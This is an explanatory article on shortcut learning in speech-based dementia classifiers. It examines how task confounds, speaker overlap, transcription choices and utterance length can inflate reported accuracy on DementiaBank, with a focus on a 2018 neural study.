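# Shortcut learning in speech-based dementia classifiers: utterance length, filler words and function words

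## How does a computer look for dementia in speech, and what is a shortcut?

A dementia classifier is a computer program that labels a sample of speech as coming from a person with dementia or from a healthy control. Most are built to detect Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, which often affects language early. Diagnosis now takes long interviews, neuropsychological tests and sometimes brain imaging, so a test that needs only a minute of speech would be useful. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) covered 51 studies of cognitive impairment and found an average accuracy of 83% for programs that use words alone and 87% for those that use both words and sound.

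Those averages don't show how the programs reach their answers. A program can get the same score by detecting an effect of the disease or by detecting something else that happened to differ between the patients' and controls' recordings.

### From a picture to a label

The speech usually comes from someone describing a picture, most often the Cookie Theft picture from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a set of tests for language disorders. In this black-and-white drawing of a kitchen, a mother dries dishes while the sink overflows, and behind her a boy on a wobbly stool takes cookies from a jar for himself and his sister. *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description* (Ambadi, Basche et al., 2021) points out that to describe the picture well, a speaker must scan the scene, find the words, put them in order and work out who is causing what. Critics call the drawing dated and culturally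 narrow, but researchers keep using it because the largest dementia studies have used it.

In the current script from TalkBank's *DementiaBank*, an online archive of such recordings, the examiner says: "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture." After ten seconds of silence the examiner prompts again, and asks for more if the speaker has produced fewer than two utterances. (An utterance is one stretch of speech as the transcriber divides it, often a sentence or a fragment.)

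Suppose a 71-year-old woman answers, "Well, the boy is, uh, up on the thing. He's taking them. And the water is running." This invented answer is enough to illustrate the whole process.

First, a human transcriber or a speech recognition program turns the recording into text. DementiaBank uses a transcript format named CHAT. UVALAL's *Transcribing in CHAT* (2014) sets out the format's rules for transcribers. Each line of speech starts with a code for the speaker, and each utterance must end with a closing mark, so someone has to decide where the utterances end. Not counting the "uh", the woman spoke 16 words. Split into three utterances, as above, they average 5.3 words each. A transcriber who heard no real break before "and" would write two utterances, and the average would rise to 8 for the same speech.

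Transcribers follow guidelines, but these leave room for judgement. In the Taiwanese study *Screening for early Alzheimer's disease*, transcribers treated a pause of at least 120 milliseconds as a possible boundary, then considered whether the meaning and grammar were complete. They did not count "uh" and "um" as words. Another team could reasonably make different choices.

Next, software turns the transcript into numbers. In the older approach, researchers choose the features themselves. *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* uses 16, including the word count, the rate of fillers (sounds such as "uh" that fill a pause), and counts of pronouns and determiners (words such as "the" or "a" that introduce a noun). Our speaker uses one filler, two pronouns and three determiners (all "the"). The newer approach uses embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network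 computes from the text or the sound, without anyone deciding in advance what each number stands for. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trains it further on patients' and controls' transcripts.

The classifier then combines the numbers into a score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights using speakers whose diagnosis is known, until patients tend to score high and controls low. A new speaker who scores above some threshold is labelled "dementia". Some systems classify parts of a recording separately and then take a vote. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) used software to cut each recording into pieces of at most ten seconds, classified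 each piece by its sound, and gave the speaker the label that most pieces received.

### The recordings behind the benchmarks

DementiaBank is part of TalkBank, a larger collection of recorded conversation and other speech, and approved researchers can access it with a password. The Pitt corpus, from the University of Pittsburgh, is its most used part and includes 104 healthy controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people with an unknown diagnosis. In *DementiaBank*, Lanzi, Saylor and colleagues count more than 250 publications that use it.

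The participants entered the study between 1983 and 1988, and many returned for yearly visits. Lindsay, Tröger and König (2021) report in *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* that researchers recruited them through a geriatric centre, local doctors and public notices. Participants had to be over 44, have at least seven years of schooling and score at least 10 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. Clinicians diagnosed dementia mainly from a history of decline and a mental status examination. In 1992 the researchers checked the diagnoses against clinical records and any available autopsies, but the labels, though good, are imperfect. Most studies use 99 of the controls, and the organisers of the W3PHIAI data challenge note that 10 of these later received a dementia-related diagnosis.

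The two groups in the corpus differ in more than their diagnosis. Both described the Cookie Theft picture, but TalkBank lists the word fluency, story recall and sentence construction recordings for the dementia group only. A classifier trained on the whole corpus could therefore do well by recognising the task, for example by labelling anyone who lists animals as a patient. The groups also differ in age and schooling. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that people aged 75 or over made 118 of the 309 picture descriptions from patients but only 20 of the 243 from controls. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* gives an average of 14.0 years of schooling for controls and 12.2 for patients. Such differences also appear outside the Pittsburgh corpus. *A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer’s disease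 detection from speech* (Petti, Baker and Korhonen, 2020) found an average age of about 67 for controls and 75 for patients across the studies that reported it.

If recordings from a speaker's repeat visits are split between the training and test data, the classifier can also succeed by recognising that person's voice or turns of phrase rather than signs of dementia.

Luz and colleagues built the ADReSS dataset to remove some of these differences. It contains recordings of 78 patients and 78 controls from the Pitt corpus, matched for age and sex, all describing the Cookie Theft picture. No speaker appears in both the training and test data. The team also reduced background noise and evened out the volume. However, the groups aren't matched for education, and the dataset is small. The test set has only 48 people, so classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by about two percentage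 points.

### What Alzheimer's disease does to language

Petti and colleagues note that trouble finding words may be among the first signs of the disease. A speaker who can't find "stool" may pause, say "uh", or settle for "thing". Speakers also use more pronouns, sometimes without making clear who or what they refer to. The review *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders* lists slow speech, frequent hesitations and more closed-class words, which are roughly the function words (determiners, pronouns, prepositions and other words with a mainly grammatical role). *The Discourse Profile in Corticobasal Syndrome* adds short utterances to the list. Grammar and articulation generally stay intact longer than meaning does.

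Speakers with cognitive impairment also convey less content. Ambadi and colleagues checked descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture for 23 items (people, objects and actions). Speakers with cognitive impairment mentioned 11 on average and unimpaired speakers 13.1, after adjustment for age, education and gender. The groups differ clearly, but a difference of about two items is weak evidence for judging one person.

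There are plausible clinical reasons to link short utterances, fillers and function words to dementia, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier that relies on them is making a mistake. A classifier that relies on "uh" may be picking up a real sign of dementia, unlike one that relies on the colour of the folder that held the transcript.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a test set holds 100 recordings, 80 from patients and 20 from controls. A classifier correctly labels 68 of the patients and 12 of the controls, so its accuracy, the share of recordings labeled correctly, is 80%. Labeling every recording "dementia" would also give 80% accuracy. Accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to always guessing the larger class.

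Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the share of correct labels in each group. The classifier gets 85% of patients and 60% of controls right, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. The constant rule gets 100% of patients and 0% of controls right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "dementia" and "control". Each F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) using the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of recordings given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of recordings truly in that category that were given the label. For "dementia", the classifier's precision is 68/76 and its recall is 68/80, so F1 is 0.87. For "control", precision is 12/24 and recall is 12/20, so F1 is only 0.55.

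| Measure | Classifier | Always "dementia" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is calculated from the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and two controls score 0.7 and 0.2, the patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

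On the 552 Pitt picture descriptions that Sun and colleagues used, always guessing Alzheimer's disease is 56% accurate. On ADReSS, which is balanced, it is 50% accurate, so 80% accuracy is a somewhat bigger achievement there. Even on balanced data, a single accuracy figure can hide a difference in how well a classifier recognises each group. The ADReSS baseline of Luz and colleagues, which used 34 language measures computed from the transcripts, reached 75% accuracy on the test set. Their recall figures imply that it correctly classified 21 of 24 controls but only 15 of 24 patients, so it missed more than a third of the patients.

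### Shortcuts, confounders and markers

No performance measure can reveal what the classifier relied on if the test recordings come from the same source as the training recordings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy example. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

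A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when the task, recording or population changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Speech recordings may contain similar cues. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on the Pitt corpus from the silent stretches alone.

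A shortcut often comes from a confounder, a factor linked to both the cue and the diagnosis that makes the cue look more informative than it is. Age is the obvious candidate. Dementia becomes more common with age, so if older people also pause more for reasons unrelated to dementia, pauses will partly reflect the speaker's age. Sheng and colleagues studied gender as a possible confounder because it may affect both the risk of dementia and the way people describe a picture. Their classifier's performance on the Pitt data differed between men and women by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap remained when they balanced the dataset. They take this as evidence of confounding, and it is suggestive, but a gap could also appear if dementia were more noticeable in the speech of one sex.

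A marker is a measurable feature of speech that changes because of the disease. In principle that is the opposite of a confounded cue, but in practice one feature can be partly both. In the invented description, the woman may have said "uh" because she couldn't find the word "stool", or out of lifelong habit. Or the "uh" may be in the transcript only because this transcriber wrote down every one, where another would have left them out. The classifier receives the same number in all three cases.

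A real marker can also stop working when the task changes. Lindsay and colleagues argue that counts of items in the Cookie Theft picture, such as how often someone says "cookie", measure performance on that task rather than language impairment itself. A classifier built on those counts might detect a real effect of the disease in that task and still be useless for a conversation about family.

It helps to ask three questions about any cue. The first is whether the disease causes it, which researchers can investigate by comparing patients with controls of the same age and schooling, and by following the same people as they decline. The second is whether the cue persists when the task and the recording change, which requires data from another source. The third is whether the model uses it. A cue can pass the first two tests and play no part in the classifier's decisions, for example because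 the classifier learned to rely on an easier one. If the classifier uses a short list of chosen features, researchers can at least start by reading their weights. Embeddings provide no such list, which is why a 2018 study of a neural classifier trained on DementiaBank tried to examine the network's internal workings.

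## What did the 2018 study of DementiaBank find inside its classifier?

In *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained neural networks on DementiaBank transcripts and used activation clustering and saliency maps to interpret the best one. They concluded that the model associated Alzheimer's disease with short bursts of speech, "uh" and "um", and "and" at the start of an utterance, and associated healthy speakers with longer utterances containing many words like "the" and "that".

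This may be a fair description of the network, but it is harder to say whether it describes Alzheimer's disease, because most of the patients' transcripts came from tasks that none of the control participants did.

### The networks and their scores

The team used 1,017 transcripts from 208 patients and 243 transcripts from 104 controls. They cut each transcript into utterances, starting a new one at each sentence or whenever the interviewer broke in. That gave 14,362 utterances, 11,458 from patients and 2,904 from controls. Each utterance was a separate example, labelled with its speaker's diagnosis. If a patient said "okay", it was labelled as Alzheimer's speech, and the network classified it without using the rest of the interview.

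All three networks first turn each word into an embedding. The convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters over three to five words at a time and detects short patterns wherever they occur. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in order and keeps a running summary, so a word near the start can affect the result at the end. The CNN-LSTM feeds the CNN's patterns into an LSTM. The team also trained a version of the CNN-LSTM on part-of-speech tags, labels such as "noun" or "verb" that software had already attached to the words in the transcripts.

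| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Alzheimer's" | none | 79.8% |
| CNN | words | 82.8% |
| LSTM | words | 83.7% |
| CNN-LSTM | words | 84.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | words and part-of-speech tags | 91.1% |

With words alone, the networks beat always giving the same answer by only three to five percentage points. The tags helped much more, cutting the error rate from 15.1% to 8.9%. The best network scored 86.6% on men and 86.2% on women, so it seems to have worked about equally well for both.

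The 2018 study reported no measure except accuracy, but it did state that the network classified almost all the patients' utterances correctly and made more of its errors on controls. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 1,436 utterances, of which about 290 would have come from controls. An error rate of 8.9% means about 128 mistakes. If nearly all of these were on controls, the network mislabelled roughly two in five of the controls' utterances.

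Di Palo and Parde (2019), in *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection*, complained that the 91% was hard to interpret because of the imbalance and the lack of other measures. They retrained the combined network on whole interviews, each cut to its first 73 words. Its accuracy, averaged over three random splits of the data, was 83.8%. By their counts, always answering "patient" would have given 83.1%. The average test set had about 22 interviews from controls, and the network labelled an average of 15.6 of them (71%) as patients.

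The network's AUC was 0.91, so it usually scored patients above controls, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it classified nearly everyone as a patient. When Di Palo and Parde modified the network and penalised mistakes on controls more heavily, it mislabelled 8 of the 22 controls.

### What the clusters contained

Activation clustering groups utterances that produce similar activity inside the network. Karlekar and colleagues read through the clusters and found several that matched earlier descriptions of Alzheimer's speech. One contained short answers such as "okay", "yes" and "fine". Another contained questions about the task, including "Did I say facts?" and "Did I say elephant?" Many clusters contained utterances that began with a word like "oh", "well" or "so", such as "Well I gotta see it".

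They then counted the part-of-speech tags in each cluster, which is more systematic than looking for patterns by eye. For the Cookie Theft picture, they published the four most common tags in three control clusters and one patient cluster.

| Cookie Theft cluster | Most common tags, as a share of all tags |
|---|---|
| Control 1 | nouns 15%, determiners 13%, present participles 7%, other participles 5% |
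| Control 2 | nouns 13%, determiners 13%, present participles 9%, other participles 9% |
| Control 3 | nouns 15%, determiners 13%, present participles 10%, other participles 10% |
| Patient | nouns 20%, determiners 14%, adjectives 5%, adverbs 4% |

The clearest difference is in the participles. A present participle is a form like "drying" in "she is drying the dishes". Neither kind of participle can have made up more than about 4% of the patient cluster, since adverbs came fourth there with 4%, compared with 5% to 10% in the control clusters. The patient cluster also has more nouns, which is odd because the disease makes nouns hard to find. Determiners hardly differ.

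The team also described a patient cluster from the story recall task, in which the examiner tells a short story and the participant repeats it. Nouns and interjections each made up 15% of the tags, followed by verbs and pronouns at 6% each.

### Three utterances, word by word

Karlekar and colleagues published three saliency maps, which colour each word according to how strongly it affected the network's score. In an utterance from a correctly classified patient, the strongest colours were on "uh", "um" and the opening "and". In an utterance from a correctly classified control, they were on "the", "that" and "is", while an "uh" was pale.

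The pale "uh" on the map shows only that one "uh" had little effect on one control's score. It doesn't support the team's inference that most controls use fillers less heavily than patients do, and this control did say "uh".

The third map shows an utterance that the network misclassified. A patient produced a long utterance that began with a conjunction and contained repeated fillers and many determiners, and the network labelled it "control". According to the team, the length and the determiners pushed the score towards "control" more strongly than the fillers and the opening conjunction pushed it towards "Alzheimer's". They add that the fillers had the second-largest influence on the result.

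The map directly supports only part of this explanation. It shows that particular words mattered, but the team describes the colours as showing the size of a word's impact. Whether a word pushed the classifier towards or away from dementia has to be inferred, mainly from the other two maps and the clusters. That inference is reasonable for fillers, since they stood out in the correctly classified patient.

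The evidence on determiners is mixed. They stood out in the correctly classified control, but their share was nearly the same in the patient and control clusters for the same picture. If the network did use "the" as a sign of health, it may have relied on how "the" combined with other words rather than how often it occurred.

The role of length is even harder to establish, because a map of words cannot show it. The team inferred it from the cluster of short answers. Balagopalan and Novikova (2020), in *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features*, trained BERT to detect Alzheimer's disease from picture descriptions and could predict an utterance's length from the activity in its third layer with 93% accuracy. BERT therefore encoded length, but this does not show that BERT, or the different network in the 2018 study, used it to classify. Long utterances also tend to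 contain more determiners, so the apparent effects of length and determiners, both towards "control", may be a single effect.

The team could have tested the explanation directly by deleting the fillers or cutting the utterance in half and running the network again. They reported no such test, so the explanation remains a plausible guess about a single utterance.

### The controls it got wrong

Karlekar and colleagues examined a random tenth of the control utterances that the network had misclassified. Of these, 36.3% were short utterances such as "okay", "alright" and "oh my", which both groups said but patients said more often. The other 63.7% were utterances anyone could have said, such as "she's drying dishes" and "stool's tipping over".

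Those percentages fit 4 and 7 utterances out of 11, so the sample was probably tiny. (Eleven would also be a tenth of about 110 errors, which agrees with the rough estimate above.)

The team suggested that the network needed more context, which is surely true, since a word like "okay" is not enough to diagnose dementia. But the mistakes also went in this direction because four in five training utterances came from patients, which makes "Alzheimer's" the best guess when an utterance contains no useful information. Some of the apparent link between short speech and dementia may come from the network defaulting to the more common label.

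### Three tasks that no control did

Karlekar and colleagues used all four tasks in the Pitt corpus, but TalkBank's list shows that the controls did only the picture description. Sun and colleagues count 309 picture descriptions from patients and 243 from controls, and the 2018 study also has 243 control transcripts. We can therefore roughly reconstruct the data the network had to learn from.

| Task | Patient transcripts | Control transcripts |
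|---|---|---|
| Cookie Theft | about 309 | 243 |
| Fluency, recall and sentences | about 708 | 0 |
| Total | 1,017 | 243 |

About 70% of the patients' transcripts came from tasks that no control did. A rule could therefore ignore the disease and label every description of the Cookie Theft picture "control" and every other transcript "patient". It would correctly label all 243 control transcripts and 708 of the 1,017 patient transcripts, or 69.6%. Its balanced accuracy would be (100% + 69.6%) / 2, or about 85%, compared with 50% for giving every transcript the same label.

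This calculation from published counts doesn't show that the network followed such a rule. The rule's plain accuracy is only about 75%, lower than the 81% from labeling every transcript as a patient's.

However, a classifier can detect both the task and the disease. Roshanzamir, Aghajan and Soleymani Baghshah (2021), in *Transformer-based deep neural network language models for Alzheimer's disease risk assessment*, criticised the 2018 study by name on this point. They imagined a classifier that answers "Alzheimer's" whenever the task isn't Cookie Theft and is 80% accurate when it is, and estimated that it would be about 92% accurate on the whole corpus. With the 2018 transcript counts, the figure is about 91%.

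They also showed that the task is easy to recognise. When they plotted BERT's embeddings of all the transcripts in two dimensions, the tasks formed completely separate groups. They therefore used only the picture descriptions in their experiments and left studies of the whole corpus out of their comparison.

That 91% isn't directly comparable with the network's 91.1%, because the imagined classifier sees a whole transcript, while the network saw one utterance at a time, and an utterance such as "okay" could come from any task. Balagopalan and Novikova provide a better comparison. They also classified single utterances, but used only picture descriptions because only patients had done the other tasks. On 5,103 utterances, BERT reached 71% accuracy, and 76% when they added measures of grammar and of informative words such as "cookie" and "stool".

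Those results allow a rough estimate of accuracy on utterances. The controls produced about 12 utterances per transcript. If the patients' picture descriptions were similar, about 3,700 of their 11,458 utterances described the picture and the other 7,750 or so came from the patient-only tasks. A classifier that recognised all 7,750 by their task, and was right about 71% to 76% of the remaining utterances, would be 87% to 89% accurate overall. Most of its correct answers would require no sign of dementia. This is only an illustration, because no real classifier could recognise the task every time and the networks differed, but the estimate is close to the accuracy Karlekar and colleagues reported.

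Some of the example sentences in the clusters also seem to come from the word fluency task, which asks people to name as many animals as they can, or things that begin with "F" or "S". Someone listing animals might ask "Did I say elephant?", and "Did I say facts?" fits the letter F. The team gave "So all the words that you can..." as an example of opening with an interjection, but it sounds like someone repeating the instructions.

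Losing track of which animals one has already named could well be a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, but healthy people lose track too, and the corpus has no recordings of healthy people doing the task. Similarly, the interjections in the story recall cluster may reflect the disease or just the effort of remembering a story, and we can't tell which from these data.

The mix of tasks probably affects length as well. Across the whole corpus, Di Palo and Parde found a median of 65 words per interview for patients and 97 for controls. (They describe all 1,049 of their patient transcripts as Cookie Theft descriptions, but only about 309 are.) On the picture descriptions alone, Roshanzamir and colleagues report averages of 101 words for patients and 112 for controls. The gap is much smaller when everyone does the same task, although medians and averages aren't strictly comparable and these figures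 don't measure utterance length.

### The same data, explained again

The problem continued after critics had pointed it out. In *Revealing the Roles of Part-of-Speech Taggers in Alzheimer Disease Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 1,049 patient and 243 control transcripts from all four tasks. Their network reached 92.2% accuracy on this mix of tasks using only counts of 27 parts of speech, which may help explain why part-of-speech tags improved the 2018 network so much.

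To find out which parts of speech affected the network's classifications, the researchers took 210 control transcripts that it had classified correctly. For each one, they looked for a change in a single part-of-speech count, along with its estimated effects on the other counts, that would switch the classification to Alzheimer's. More past-tense verbs, more names, or fewer verbs ending in "-ing" could each cause the switch.

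We would also expect these differences between retelling a story and describing a picture. In one of the recall stories, George Miller and his granddaughter Melanie set off to visit his childhood home. People retelling it will use names and the past tense, while people describing the Cookie Theft picture will probably say that the mother is drying dishes and the sink is overflowing.

The example transcripts that Wen and colleagues print show the same thing. The control describes the kitchen, while the patient produces unconnected sentences about a lead pencil, a blossoming tree and a child who may have to go to hospital. The patient's sentences plainly come from the sentence construction task.

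The team carefully analyzed what their network used, and their answer may well be correct. They identified 12 important features, found that three (adverbs, pronouns and nouns) agreed with earlier research, and offered most of the rest as possible new clues to the disease. But they also reported that only the dementia group did the other three tasks, and under limitations they wrote, "we do not see any limitations".

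Another response is to generate the missing control answers. *MEMOR-E* (2026), which describes an assistive robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, uses a large language model to write them for the recall, fluency and sentence tasks. This evens out the number of patient and control answers, but in those tasks only the patient answers now come from people. A classifier trained on them could succeed by telling human speech from generated text.

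### What survives within one task

The 2018 network can't have relied only on recognising the task. It misclassified control utterances such as "she's drying dishes" and "stool's tipping over", which describe the Cookie Theft picture. A network that labelled every description of that picture as healthy would have got both right.

The cluster comparison for Cookie Theft is also stronger evidence than the rest of the analysis, because both groups were describing the same picture, so differences between tasks can't explain why the patient cluster had fewer participles. Fewer participles could mean that patients said less about what the people in the picture were doing and more about what was there. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The team chose one patient cluster to represent the group, published only the top four tags, and gave no measure of how much the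 shares vary by chance. Patients and controls in the corpus also differ in age and schooling, which could affect how they describe a picture.

Later results suggest that picture descriptions do contain useful information. Roshanzamir and colleagues used only these descriptions and reached 88% accuracy by classifying each sentence with BERT and then taking a vote across the transcript. Always choosing the larger group would have given about 51%. But their 500 descriptions came from only 269 people, so some people contributed more than one, which is a separate problem.

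### The same speakers in training and test

Karlekar and colleagues used 80% of their data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They do not say whether they kept each speaker's utterances in the same set. The 312 speakers averaged 46 utterances each, so if they divided the utterances at random, almost every speaker in the test set would also have been in the training set.

Suppose a patient with Alzheimer's disease calls the children "kiddies" in five utterances and nobody else uses the word. If four of the five are in the training data, the network learns to associate "kiddies" with the disease and correctly classifies the fifth in the test data. This raises the test score, but only because the same patient appears in both sets, so it doesn't help the network classify new patients.

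Keeping each interview together wouldn't be enough, because some people were interviewed more than once. *Beyond Individual Features* reports that the 552 picture descriptions came from 292 people. Luz and colleagues warned that earlier studies had classified sessions instead of people.

A recent experiment on depression shows how large the effect can be. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut recorded interviews with 189 people into short segments and set aside 714 segments from 38 speakers as a test set. They then trained the same networks on two sets of 5,117 segments. The first set contained none of the test speakers. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with other segments from the test speakers. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, so the only important difference was whether the training data included the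 test speakers.

One network was 97.7% accurate on speakers who also appeared in its training data and 58.7% accurate on new speakers. In the first case, the team could also use the network's internal representation to identify the speaker, out of 38 people, with 91% accuracy, compared with under 3% by guessing. Training the network to obscure the speaker's identity raised accuracy on new speakers only slightly, to 62.4%.

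The gap was much smaller for another type of network, and all the networks worked from sound. The 2018 study used transcripts, which preserve vocabulary, phrasing and perhaps the transcriber's habits, but not the voice, so the effect there could be far smaller. The experiment shows why the missing detail matters, but it can't be used to estimate how much that detail inflated the 91.1%.

*Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review, found that speech studies still rarely state explicitly how they kept participants in the training data out of the test data, and that several report very high accuracy on one corpus but no such safeguard.

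Mahajan and Baths (2021), in *Acoustic and Language Based Deep Learning Approaches for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection*, rebuilt the 2018 network, including the part-of-speech tags, and trained it on ADReSS, which has one picture description per person. It classified 33 of the 48 people in the test set correctly (68.75%), fewer than the 75% that Luz and colleagues got from 34 simple language measures. On the full corpus the network had mostly failed on controls, but on ADReSS it recognised 20 of 24 controls and only 13 of 24 patients.

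Mahajan and Baths considered repeated speakers the main reason for the drop. They may be right, but they believed that the 2018 study had used only the Cookie Theft task, so they didn't consider the other three tasks. ADReSS removes the patient-only tasks, the repeated speakers and the differences in age and sex at once. It also has 156 transcripts instead of 1,260, and neural networks usually do worse with less data. To find out how much each change contributed, researchers would have to retrain the network repeatedly, changing one thing each time. For instance, they could separate the speakers while keeping all four tasks and the same amount of training data.

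## Is short speech a sign of dementia or a product of how speech is recorded and cut?

Karlekar and colleagues concluded that their network associated short bursts of speech with Alzheimer's disease. But "short" can mean at least four things, and a person's speech can be short in one sense and not in another.

Suppose a man describes the Cookie Theft picture in a 60-second recording. He talks for 32 seconds, the examiner talks for 8, and the other 20 are silent. He says 80 words, which the transcriber divides into ten utterances, an average of 8 words each. Longer pauses would lengthen the recording without changing his speaking time, word count or words per utterance. If the transcriber had joined his utterances in pairs, only the words per utterance would change.

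These measures give different results in real data too. According to *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025), the ADReSS training audio lasts about 56 minutes for patients and 74 minutes for controls. With 54 people in each group, that is about 62 seconds per patient and 82 per control. But Luz and colleagues used software to cut the audio of the whole dataset wherever the sound fell below a set loudness, and got slightly more pieces from each patient (27 on average) than from each control (25).

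*Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease* (Saeedi, Hetjens and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 11 studies in several languages. Patients' stretches of speech between pauses were 0.57 seconds shorter on average, but the total duration, including pauses, did not differ significantly. In six of the 11 studies, people read a text aloud, which fixes the number of words, so a patient who reads slowly produces a longer recording.

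### How transcribers, examiners and software set the length

Words per utterance depend on where the transcriber divides the speech, and transcribers follow different rules. A contributor to *Syntactic Complexity Measure?*, a mailing-list discussion about the CHAT transcript format, recommends splitting "I went to the store, but I didn't find anything to buy" before "but", though most readers would see one sentence. *Transcribing the Stories*, a University of Alberta manual for children's stories, also bases utterance boundaries on grammar, regardless of intonation. The Taiwanese team that started from pauses of 120 milliseconds would probably divide some of the same speech differently.

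Examiners can also change utterance length by prompting or interrupting. Suppose a patient says 25 words in two utterances. The examiner asks whether there is anything else, and the patient answers, "No. That's all." The transcript is now longer, with 28 words in four utterances, but the average utterance has fallen from 12.5 words to 7. In the 2018 study, a new utterance also began whenever the interviewer broke in, so a talkative interviewer could shorten a patient's utterances without the patient doing anything differently.

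Studies differ in when examiners prompt people to say more. In *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very Early Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Mueller, Koscik and colleagues, 2018), a Wisconsin study, examiners asked a scripted question only if someone gave an unusually brief answer, such as one or two sentences. In *Analysis of word number and content in discourse of patients* (de Lira, Minett and colleagues, 2014), a São Paulo study, examiners avoided interrupting but encouraged people "as needed". If patients need more encouragement than healthy speakers, they get more chances to add words, which shrinks the difference in total words between the two groups.

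Recordings also contain the interviewer's voice. *ASR-Agnostic Multimodal Spectrotemporal Modeling for Early Dementia Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that reached only 53% accuracy on the Pitt recordings, and attributes this partly to interviewer speech that was not separated from the participants' speech. The paper does not test that explanation, but any measure of duration taken from such audio includes both speakers.

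Software that measures speaking time may treat any sufficiently loud sound as speech. Sun and colleagues point out that the Pitt recordings exist in an original and a denoised version, and that researchers often don't say which they used. The software could therefore measure two different speaking times for the same spoken description.

The task can also affect utterance length. Someone naming animals may produce one-word utterances whatever their health, and in the Pitt corpus only patients did that task.

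### What could a classifier do with length alone?

ADReSS avoids the problem of different tasks, since everyone describes the same picture. *Beyond surface form* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) reports that its transcripts average 90 words for patients (standard deviation 51) and 105 for controls (standard deviation 50). The 15-word difference is small compared with the variation within each group.

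To see how small, divide the difference by the typical standard deviation:

d = (105 − 90) / 50.5 ≈ 0.30

If lengths follow a normal distribution in both groups, this gives the AUC of a classifier that scores shorter transcripts higher:

AUC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The √2 appears because the difference in length between two randomly chosen people varies more than one person's length does.

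The best single cut-off would be about 97 words. Labelling everyone below it "dementia" would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are approximate because they assume that transcript lengths are normally distributed, which would give about 4% of patients fewer than zero words. With 78 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups runs from roughly no difference to 31 words.

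Utterance length separates the groups no better in the Pitt picture descriptions. *Beyond Individual Features* gives a median of 8.58 words per utterance for people with dementia and 9.08 for controls. The rank-based effect size is 0.13, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. Both groups produced a median of 12 utterances, and the share of utterances with three words or fewer was almost the same (14.3% and 13.3%). If very short utterances are about equally common in both groups when everyone describes the same picture, the clusters of short answers in the 2018 study may be due in large part to the other tasks.

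So length alone can't explain accuracies of 75% or 80% on ADReSS, but it could contribute to them in combination with other cues. The 75% baseline of Luz and colleagues uses 34 language measures, including duration, the number of utterances and the average utterance length.

### Clinical studies disagree about total words

Mueller and colleagues recorded 264 people twice, about two years apart. At the second visit, 64 of them had early mild cognitive impairment, meaning subtle weaknesses on memory or thinking tests that are too mild for the usual diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. At the first recording, this group averaged 11.6 words per utterance, against 15.7 for the healthy group. But they said slightly more words in total, 114 against 103, a difference that could easily be chance. The transcribers didn't know who was impaired, so their expectations can't have produced the shorter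 utterances.

*Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease*, a small study, found a larger difference in the same direction. All six patients produced shorter sentences than the controls. They also spoke less than half as fast, at 60 words per minute against 136. Their total word count was almost a third lower, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

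De Lira and colleagues found that 15 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease averaged 39 words when describing the Cookie Theft picture, while 20 controls averaged 99.

| Data | Words per utterance, impaired / healthy | Total words, impaired / healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt picture descriptions | 8.6 / 9.1 | not compared here |
| ADReSS | not compared here | 90 / 105 |
| Wisconsin, early impairment | 11.6 / 15.7 | 114 / 103 |
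| Bengali speakers | 4.3 / 7.7 | 322 / 466 |
| São Paulo, mild Alzheimer's | not compared here | 39 / 99 |

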